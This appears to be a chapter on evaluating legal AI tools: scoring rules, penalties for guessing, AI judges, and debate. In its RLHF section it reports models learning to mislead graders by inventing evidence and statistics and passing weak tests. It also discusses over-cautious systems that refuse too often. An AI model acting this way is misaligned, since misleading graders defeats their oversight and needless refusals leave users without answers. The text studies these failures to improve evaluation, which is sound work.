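In the LaborBench repeat test, Lexis+ AI changed half of its answers, while Westlaw AI was perfectly consistent only because it always answered "true". Such a system will pass every test in which the answer should stay the same. It would fail the negation test, because it would say "true" to both a statement and its opposite. A tester should therefore include some pairs whose answers should differ.

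Consistency tests cannot detect an error that a system makes consistently. A system that has never found West Virginia's provision can answer that there is no such provision, however the question is worded or negated, and pass every test. Passing one kind of test also doesn't mean that a system will pass the others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation, large violations of the negation test fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

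Questions with a false premise can catch some errors that consistency tests miss, because the tester already knows that the right response should correct the premise. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that general-purpose models often answered such questions as if the premise were true. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool did much better and often corrected the premise.

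If experts have time to research only some of the answers, contradictory pairs are a good place to start, because each pair on a settled or obscure question must contain an error. But they should also research a random sample of the consistent answers, as they would when auditing an answer key.

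## Why graders reward confident wrong answers and how to prevent it

The checks on citations and consistency work only if somebody has time to carry them out. When nobody does, a confident wrong answer can get a higher grade than an honest "I don't know". Right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing, and graders who cannot look up the law judge an answer by its tone, detail and length. A system trained on such grades can also get better at convincing graders even if its legal answers don't improve.

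### Why guessing pays

Suppose a system does not know whether West Virginia may recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. It can guess, or it can *abstain* by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, and a coin toss on a yes/no question earns 0.5.

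*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of marking, whatever the system believes about the answer. This applies to legal research tools too, because a guess can still earn a point when the search finds nothing. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth benchmark's rubric may give "I don't know" less credit than a fair answer with factual errors.

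The researchers also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. When both models were told always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often.

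The usual remedy is to make wrong answers cost points. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A system with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). A tester who wants the system to answer only when it is more than t sure should therefore set

L = t / (1 − t)

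For thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the penalties for a wrong answer are 1, 3 and 9 points. (The 2025 version misprints the 3 as 2.) Giving t points for an abstention, where t is the threshold, and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. The penalty reverses their order, though both would have scored higher by never answering.

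Some university entrance exams in India have penalized wrong answers, as did older versions of the American SAT. Students know the rule before they start. Kalai and colleagues want AI tests to state the penalty as well, in each question, because otherwise a system has to guess how much caution the tester wants.

Marking also influences which improvements developers adopt. The researchers had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed, much like the repeat test for consistency:

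| | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

(The shares of wrong answers can be calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.) The check lowered every model's accuracy but improved every model's score when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1. The models are no longer current, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would still have a reason to reject the check.

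### What graders go by when they cannot check

SimpleQA has an answer key, so a grader can penalize nearly every wrong answer. A grader of legal answers may have only the text of the answer.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, shows how little the form of an answer can reveal. He gave 38 language models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage that looked relevant. These are the results when the models had to explain their answers:

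| | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning correct | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The passage reduced the models' correct answers by about a fifth, but a grader who checked only for a coherent explanation would hardly have noticed. On average, the models also rated problems as easier when they included the passage. Legal questions often come with irrelevant facts, so something similar could happen in law, though the effect may not be as large.

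People who need legal advice are in the position of a grader who cannot check. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, wrote 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, based on the kind people post on Reddit. ChatGPT-4o and three lawyers each gave advice on them. Participants living in the UK then rated how confident they would feel acting on it, from 1 to 9:

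| | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, repeated (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source stated (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People who did not know the source were more willing to act on the AI's advice than on the lawyers'. When the researchers named the source, the difference was no longer statistically significant, mainly because ratings for the lawyers were higher. The evidence that the label itself mattered is weak, because the test for that effect only just reached significance. In a third experiment, 110 other people could tell the AI's advice from the lawyers' more often than by chance, so the texts did differ recognizably.

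One question came from someone whose council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on timber. ChatGPT recommended complying with the council and cited sections of two planning statutes. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no permission, whatever its material or color, unless the property is listed or in a conservation area or national park. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build, and they could not tell from the style of the two answers which was right.

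Schneiders and colleagues measured willingness to act on the advice, not whether the advice was right, so their study cannot show how often people would have followed a mistake. They also did not vary tone separately from content. The best evidence on how tone affects legal experts comes from the contract law professors. They favored longer answers, but a confident tone had no clear effect on their choices.

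### How the penalty depends on detection

A penalty works only on errors that the grader catches. The following example is invented, but it shows how much this matters. A system's guess is right with probability p. If it is wrong, the grader catches the error with probability d, and a caught error costs k points. Right answers and uncaught errors both earn 1 point, and an abstention earns 0. The average score from guessing is

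p + (1 − p)(1 − d) − (1 − p)dk

If a system has a 20% chance of being right and the grader catches 30% of errors, a guess earns an average of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76 points from correct answers and missed errors. It loses an average of 0.8 × 0.3 × k = 0.24k points, where k is the penalty for a caught error. Guessing therefore gains points on average unless k is more than about 3.2. If the grader caught every error, a penalty above 0.25 would be enough to make guessing lose points on average.

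To make a system answer only when it is more than t sure, the tester needs

k = 1 / ((1 − t)d) − 1

With d = 1 this is the same as t / (1 − t). As detection falls, the penalty has to grow:

| Answer only if more than this sure | All errors caught | 60% caught | 30% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 75% | 3 | 5.7 | 12.3 |
| 90% | 9 | 15.7 | 32.3 |

A tester who overlooks this will set the penalty far too low. Suppose the tester deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. If the graders catch only 30% of errors, that threshold falls to about 17%. If they catch fewer than 25%, answering raises the expected score even when the answer is certainly wrong.

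Very large penalties also cause problems, because graders sometimes mark right answers wrong. If this happens to 5% of right answers and the penalty is 12.3, a right answer earns only a third of a point on average, and the confidence threshold for answering rises from the intended 75% to 90%. One caught error also cancels the points from a dozen right answers, so the ranking may depend on which errors the graders happened to notice. Improving detection is usually better than continuing to raise the penalty.

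Graders are less likely to catch a fluent error with plausible citations than a clumsy one, so a system can raise its score by making its errors more convincing. The example doesn't show this effect because it also assumes that every error is equally easy to catch.

### Training a system to convince

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People grade a model's answers, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict their grades, and the developers then train the first model to get high predicted grades. If the graders approve some wrong answers, the training can reward whatever made those answers convincing.

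*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 graders, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes and access to the text. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests on it. They earned up to $9 for a correct verdict and as little as $1 for a confident wrong one.

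The researchers used 250 questions per task to compare models before and after training. For the reading task, they tried one reward model based on human verdicts about such arguments and another based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because graders in a pilot study tended to write simple tests.

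| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were wrong, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All verdicts that were wrong, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

(The first two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

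Training the model raised the share of answers graders approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly raised the share that were correct. With the specific reward, graders ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The graders were still making an effort. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

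The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, picked misleading passages from the text and contradicted itself less. One grader approved a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Some programs written by a trained model passed every test the graders wrote but failed many of the official ones. The legal equivalent would be a grader who checks only whether each cited case exists. Training on those grades would reward citing real cases, whether or not they supported the answer.

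In the invented example, the specific reward cut detection from 59% to about 35%. To keep the threshold at 75%, the penalty for a caught error would have to rise from about 5.8 points to 10.5.

### The challenge to these results

The models in this study were small and are now old, and the training setup has since been seriously criticized. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the text at all. Because the answering model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognize one, the answering model could learn little except persuasion.

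The critics repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, this time giving both models the full text and using a newer answering model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying flat. When they shortened the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. So the newer model or the other adjustments must explain part of the difference.

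Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that withholding the text was realistic, because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long document. This is true of many legal graders, but it does not explain why the answering model also lacked the text. The original paper did not mention either restriction.

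After this critique, the study is poor evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues still consider the danger real, however, and they re-ran only one of the three settings, without repeating the human grading. Their critique also barely affects the finding that, even before the disputed training, graders approved over 40% of the wrong answers to the reading questions. Those graders had the text and were paid more for being right, so a lawyer with ten minutes and no legal database may well do no better.

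### Credit for abstention and honest confidence

A tester can start by giving credit for abstention and stating the marking rule in the instructions. The main difficulty is choosing how confident a model should be before it answers. A threshold of 50% may be enough for a quick search that a lawyer will check anyway, but someone asking about a filing deadline needs a much higher one. Publishing scores for several thresholds avoids imposing one choice on every user. Developers can also train models to abstain below a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty produces a model with one fixed threshold, and proposes a method for training a model to follow whatever threshold the user states.

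The tester also has to define abstention. If no authority has decided a question, an answer that explains this is correct and should earn full marks. "I could not find the rule" is an abstention. An answer that reaches a conclusion and then recommends seeing a lawyer isn't an abstention, and if its conclusion is wrong, it should lose points like any other wrong answer.

For a finer-grained measure, graders can ask for a confidence level with each answer and use the Brier score to compare it with the outcome. Language models can contain useful information about their own reliability. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's measured confidence predicted its errors, and predicted when the model would abstain far better than question difficulty did.

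The first of this method's two weaknesses is that it rewards a system for predicting whether the grader will approve its answer, rather than whether the answer is legally correct. In the invented example, the system was right 20% of the time, but the grader would approve its answers 76% of the time. The system therefore gets its best Brier score by claiming 76% confidence. Testers should score confidence only on questions whose answers they have checked against the law.

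A model can report its confidence accurately without being useful. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A model that is always right but always reports 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration. The tester should therefore publish accuracy next to any confidence score.

### Making errors easier to catch

Requiring sources gives the grader something to check, but sources can make a wrong answer more persuasive if nobody opens them. The graders who believed made-up statistics had the text and could have searched it. A good precaution is to require an exact quotation and a section or page number for every important claim. Software can then confirm that the quotation appears in the source, leaving the grader to judge whether it supports the claim. A good "no" answer may have no provision to quote, so the system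 should instead list what it searched, as the answer key does.

Planted errors help to show whether agreement between graders can be trusted, and they also give an estimate of how many errors the graders catch. Realistic errors can be taken from published studies, such as Westlaw AI's answer about Alaska. The tester should also plant answers known to be right, because a grader who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

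A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If graders catch 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. The penalty for a 75% threshold could therefore be between about 4 and 9 points. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%, and the penalty to between about 5 and 7 points. An expert must confirm that each planted error is wrong, so preparing 100 is a lot of work. The estimate will also be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the system's own. Wen and colleagues used the simpler method of screening their graders on practice examples, but that shows only how graders perform when they know they are being tested.

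More time helps if the grader uses it to look up the law. Spending an hour and a half on each of 100 answers, as the Labor Department's lawyers seem to do, would take 150 hours, compared with about 17 hours at ten minutes each. A compromise is to spend ten minutes grading each answer, then have another expert spend an hour and a half on each of 20 chosen at random. This takes about 47 hours and shows how many of the system's own errors the quick grading missed in those 20.

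### Reward models for grounded answers

Another option is to train the reward model to check answers against their sources. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, began with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they made several sets of ten passages. Half the sets included the passage with the answer. The other half left out that passage and everything on the same topic, so the right response was to abstain.

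Four language models produced 2,400 responses using these passages. An AI judge labelled whether each response attempted an answer and, if so, whether the answer was faithful to the passages, correct and complete. The researchers used the labels to build 1,220 pairs, each with a better and a worse response, and trained reward models to pick the better one. Random choice would be right 50% of the time.

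| Training of the model Ministral-8B | Better response chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General pairs about using sources | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs with lengths balanced | 81.8% |
| General pairs and balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

The original pairs of legal responses barely helped training because the responses differed in length. An abstention is usually much shorter than an answer, so a model can learn to prefer short or long responses without learning when to abstain. After the researchers rewrote the responses to similar lengths, the same legal questions became far more useful for training.

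Some of the improvement carried over to other areas of law. On yes/no questions about US housing statutes, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, the model almost always answered "yes", so it was right on all the questions where the answer was "yes" and on 0.3% of those where it was "no". After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions. On bar exam questions, accuracy rose by only about four points, which could be chance. Two other models improved little on either test.

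No legal experts checked the AI judge's labels, and the main test had only 156 pairs. Franzone and colleagues also did not train an answering system with their reward models, so it is unknown whether doing so would produce better legal answers.

The rule for choosing the better response is also flawed. If the passages contain the answer, it ranks any attempt above an abstention, even an attempt that contradicts the passages. This discourages needless refusals, but it rewards confident wrong answers in the cases where a grader could catch them. A safer rule would rank a correct answer first, an abstention second and a wrong answer last.

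### When a system refuses too much

Any reward for caution risks favoring systems that don't answer the question. When Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 or 9 points for wrong answers, all four of their models scored below zero without the consistency check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. The many incomplete answers from Ask Practical Law AI show the same risk in a legal product.

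Here are two invented systems, each tested on 100 questions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72 | 47 |
| Wrong | 18 | 3 |
| Abstained | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy when it answers | 80% | 94% |
| Score with no penalty | 72 | 47 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 44 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 18 | 38 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −90 | 20 |

System B scores higher than System A when the penalty is above about 1.7, which corresponds to a threshold of about 63%. Neither system is better for every user, so the tester should publish the first three rows and let users apply their own penalty.

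These rows don't show whether B was right to abstain on half of the questions. To find out, the tester can ask those questions again and tell the system to make its best guess. If most of the guesses are right, the system is too cautious. By this test, GPT-5-mini was not too cautious on SimpleQA. Telling it to guess turned abstentions into answers on about 62% of all the questions, but the share it answered correctly rose by only six percentage points, so roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong.

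*CalibraRL* (2026) describes a training method that discourages both wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions in systems that answer from supplied documents. In legal tests, settled questions are the best safeguard against both unnecessary abstentions and needless hedging. The tester should report abstentions separately for settled, obscure, contested and open questions, and count an abstention on a settled question as a failure.

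## Using AI judges and giving human graders AI help

A lawyer who spends ten minutes on each answer needs almost 170 hours to grade a thousand. An AI judge can grade them far faster, but it may make the same mistakes as the system it is grading, and its grades are hardest to check on the questions where lawyers are least sure. AI can also help lawyers grade by breaking an answer into smaller claims or arguing for and against it.

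### Setting up an AI judge

An AI judge's prompt contains the question, the answer to be graded, the scoring instructions and usually a reference answer. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German law, used a typical design. Its judge was given the task, a reference solution and the answer, but not told who had written the answer. The judge scored ten qualities, such as whether the answer identified the issues and applied the law to the facts. The researchers then converted the total to the scale used in German law exams.

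The prompt should also cover answers that depart from the reference. The judges in *GPBam* (2026), another benchmark of German law, give credit for a departure only if it is legally sound. The prompt also needs a rule for sources. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a judge prompt for mathematics tells the judge to reject any solution that relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, because the result may not exist. A legal version could tell the judge to reject any claim that cites a source without a quotation the judge can check.

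In side-by-side comparisons, an AI judge may favor whichever answer comes first, the longer answer, or one from its own family of models, as *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes. Testers usually guard against the effect of order by running each comparison twice with the answers swapped. If the judge picks the same answer both times, the tester accepts the verdict. If it picks whichever answer comes first both times, its choice depended on position, and the tester can record a tie or send the pair to a lawyer. Swapping doesn't correct a preference for longer answers, and avoiding a preference for related models requires a judge from a different developer.

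Persuasive wording can also sway AI judges. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added such wording to wrong solutions of mathematics problems without changing the mathematics. All 14 AI judges they tested gave some of the wrong solutions higher marks. Larger models were not much more resistant, and warning the judges in the prompt removed only part of the effect. These judges are now old, but a tester can repeat the experiment on a current one by rewriting a few wrong legal answers more persuasively.

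### How much a reference answer helps

The best evidence on AI judges of legal answers comes from *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,331 pairs of answers to questions about Chinese law. (Franzone and colleagues' set of pairs about criminal law in Victoria has the same name, but only an AI judge labelled it.) About 30 models wrote the answers. Legal annotators wrote rubrics, and software or an AI model used them to score each answer. The researchers then paired answers whose scores clearly differed and kept only the pairs where a human checker agreed with the automatic verdict.

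A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it picks the better answer, so guessing would give 50%:

| Judge | Without a reference answer | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 79.3% |

The small model Qwen3-14B did almost as well with a reference answer as the best judge did without one. Using specialized models did not make up for the lack of a reference. The best existing model trained specifically as a reward model scored 78.3%, one that the researchers trained on legal data scored 79.0%, and LegalOne-8B, a model built for legal work, scored 74.7%. Asking the judges to write their own rubric first did not reliably help, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's score by nearly nine points. A reference can also make a judge less accurate when many different answers would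 be good. On drafting tasks such as indictments, it lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5.

To check how reliable the labels are, people judged 5% of the pairs again without seeing the earlier verdicts. The new verdicts matched the earlier ones 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties. Because this sample was only about 67 pairs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 87%.

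Claude Opus 4.7 therefore matched the labels at least as often as the human annotators matched each other. This does not show that it judges law better than they do. The researchers had thrown out every pair on which the automatic verdict and the human checker disagreed, and those pairs are probably the hardest for AI judges. The better answers were also a third longer on average, so a judge may have scored well just by favoring long answers.

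### Checking the judge against experts

Before relying on a judge, the tester has experts grade a sample of answers without seeing the judge's marks, and compares the two sets. Many studies report only the correlation, which shows whether the judge gives higher marks to the answers that the experts liked better. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) explain in *Judge's Verdict* that this isn't enough, because a judge that is consistently a little too harsh can have a correlation of 0.95 with the experts and a kappa of only 0.45. They tested 54 judges on general questions with reference answers. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those 36 agreed with people at least about as well as people agreed with each other.

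An AI judge's agreement with experts is best compared with the experts' agreement with each other, because no grader can match two experts who disagree. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which is not about law, an AI judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52 on one type of label, close to the 0.54 between two experts. The judge's kappa would look poor without that comparison.

Grading of German law exams is similarly noisy. According to Nagl and colleagues, when 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams, the highest and lowest marks for each exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on a scale from 0 to 18. Nagl and colleagues therefore collected three blind reviews for each of 45 solutions and tested whether an AI judge could replace one of the reviewers without making the marks less consistent. Two of the six judges met this standard on solutions written by people.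 Anyone using a judge to test AI systems should separately check that it also meets the standard on answers written by AI.

A judge can also agree with experts on most answers and still miss most errors. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used a panel of AI judges to look for flawed items in a grammar test. About 5.5% of the items were flawed, but the panel flagged only 1.7% of all items, so it missed at least two thirds of the flawed ones. It still looked accurate because most items were sound. The tester should report how many of the wrong answers a judge caught, as well as how often it agreed with the experts.

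### When the experts are unsure

This kind of validation treats the experts' marks as correct. Suppose three lawyers grade 100 answers and all overlook West Virginia's food stamp provision, so they approve ten answers that deny it exists. Judge A agrees with the lawyers on all 100 answers. Judge B marks those ten wrong and agrees with the lawyers on the other 90. The tester picks A because it has the higher agreement rate, although B graded every answer correctly. Adjusting a judge's prompt to increase its agreement with the lawyers also favors versions that repeat the lawyers' mistakes.

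The problem also arises when experts legitimately disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 exam answers, using the same official answers and grading rules. They all gave similar marks on ten of the answers. The other five were all responses to one question, and the examiners disagreed on how to mark them. Some of these responses reached the right result without citing the decisive provision, and the rules included no guidance on how many points to deduct for that. One examiner gave those responses 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave them 6 to 8.

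On these disputed answers, 22 of the 26 AI judges gave marks in or near the range of the two more generous examiners, and none consistently agreed with the strict one. A tester who saw only the AI marks would not have known about the dispute. Three of the strongest judges had an alpha of 0.77 with each other over all 15 answers, compared with 0.36 for the examiners, mainly because they all took the same side. Fifteen answers is a very small sample, and only one question caused the split, but the study shows how choosing the judge that agrees best with a panel can remove the minority's view from the test.

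The tester can avoid much of this by validating the judge on questions whose answers reviewers have checked against the law, including obscure questions that experts tend to get wrong. Contested questions have no single correct mark to validate against. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) warns that reducing the experts' views to one "gold" mark can distort the comparison between judges. It is better to let each expert list every mark they would accept, and to count the judge as wrong only when its mark is on none of the lists.

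### Several judges, the same mistakes

Using several AI judges sometimes helps. *GPBam* cites a study of German exam scripts in which combining three models raised agreement with the examiners by up to 0.15 on a weighted kappa over the best single model. As with human graders, though, combining marks does not remove errors that all the judges share.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

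An AI judge that has no reference and relies on its own answer gives distorted scores. It marks a wrong answer correct when it makes the same mistake as the system, and marks a correct answer wrong when it is mistaken and the system is not. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, so an older model is a poor judge of a newer, stronger one.

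Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel contains about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

judges. The researchers made ten judges from five small open models by giving each model two different prompts. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4 judges. Each was right about 92% of the time on pairs of general chatbot answers. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. It was actually right 93% of the time, and on a second data set it did slightly worse than the judges' average.

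A different type of AI judge may not catch the first one's errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of grading model. The four AI judges in *Magis-Bench* (2026) ranked systems almost identically on legal tasks (agreement of 0.984 out of 1), but because judges can share errors, this is little evidence that lawyers would rank the systems the same way. Disagreement between judges is more useful, because at least one of them has probably made a mistake and a lawyer can look into it.

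### Splitting an answer into points

AI can make grading easier for lawyers instead of replacing them. For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) interviewed four lawyers and found that they usually review a colleague's work claim by claim. Their tool, LeMAJ, has a language model split an answer about a contract into separate points. A lawyer or the model then labels each point as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important points that are missing.

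In one example, the question is what a contract's payment terms are. The answer contains two correct points (payment follows a schedule, and invoices are due within 45 days) and one irrelevant point. It omits that the service can be suspended for late payment. Correctness is the number of correct points divided by the total number of correct and incorrect points, which here is 2 out of 2, or 100%. The relevance score, which also accounts for irrelevant and missing points, is 67%.

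The researchers had lawyers grade 150 answers about contracts with and without the tool:

| Share of answers on which the lawyers agreed | Whole answer, five-point scale | Point by point |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 77% | 88% |
| Relevance | 53% | 54% |

Splitting the answer into points helped the lawyers agree on whether it was true but not on what mattered to the client. Part of the gain in agreement may come from the change in scale. Two lawyers who find nothing false in an answer might give it a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale, but they would both give it 100% when labeling points. The lawyers also had the contract in front of them, so the study cannot show whether splitting helps when a grader has to search a state's code.

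Enguehard and colleagues also let the AI judge approve answers it rated fully correct and mostly relevant, so lawyers reviewed only the rest. This saved up to 50% of the lawyers' time on the company's own contracts and up to 30% on public ones. But on the company's contracts, where nearly all the answers were correct, the judge's correctness scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the lawyers' scores. Before copying this approach, a tester should have lawyers check a sample of the approved answers.

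### Letting two AI systems argue

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. If one system argued that Alaska may deduct overpaid food stamps and cited the child support statute, its opponent could quote the words that limit the statute to child support. The judge would need to read only that provision. Debate could also help with obscure rules, because a system arguing that West Virginia may deduct them would have a reason to keep searching until it found section 21A-6-17. If it did not find the section, the judge would probably side with the wrong answer.

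Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser. The advantage was clearest when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A lawyer grading answers without a legal database is more like the judge who could not see the text.

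The largest recent study with human judges is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. It used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. Each of the 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after the arguments. By design, about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. The researchers ran the debates past AI judges too:

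| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people, but their accuracy in the main debate condition was still only 57.6%, a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that about 92 people were in that condition, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%. Voting worked better than discussion, which did not make human groups more accurate. Results for AI judges were mixed, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance.

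A single critique may be enough, without further rounds of debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or visual puzzles, a second model (the critic) agree or object, and a weaker model (the judge) decide whether the solution was right. In three of five combinations of models, the critic lowered the judge's rate of approving wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the solution less often when it had the critic's opinion.

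Neither study used legal questions, but others have. In *L-MAD* (2026), groups of AI agents discussed legal questions and did up to 8% better than a single model. Adding agents helped, but adding rounds made the agents repeat and approve each other's mistakes. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) included a data set about contracts and found that having an AI judge settle the debate helped less on legal tasks. In *ASP2LJ* (2025), simulated lawyers argued before an AI judge that predicted court judgments. AI models made the decisions in all three studies, so they do not show whether a debate would help a lawyer grade an answer. For now, the most promising aid is a single written critique in which every objection comes with a quotation and a section number. The lawyer should form a first opinion before reading it.

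### Dividing the work

The evidence supports giving AI judges the answers that they can compare with something reliable, and giving lawyers the rest:

| Type of answer | Who should grade it |
|---|---|
| Short answer to a question whose answer reviewers have checked against the law | AI judge |
| Long answer to a settled question, with a reference answer and specific criteria | AI judge, with a lawyer checking a sample |
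| Answer to an obscure question that nobody has researched yet | Lawyer with access to the code |
| Answer to a contested or open question | Lawyer, perhaps with an AI critique |
| Any answer on which AI judges disagree, or on which a verdict changes when the order does | Lawyer |

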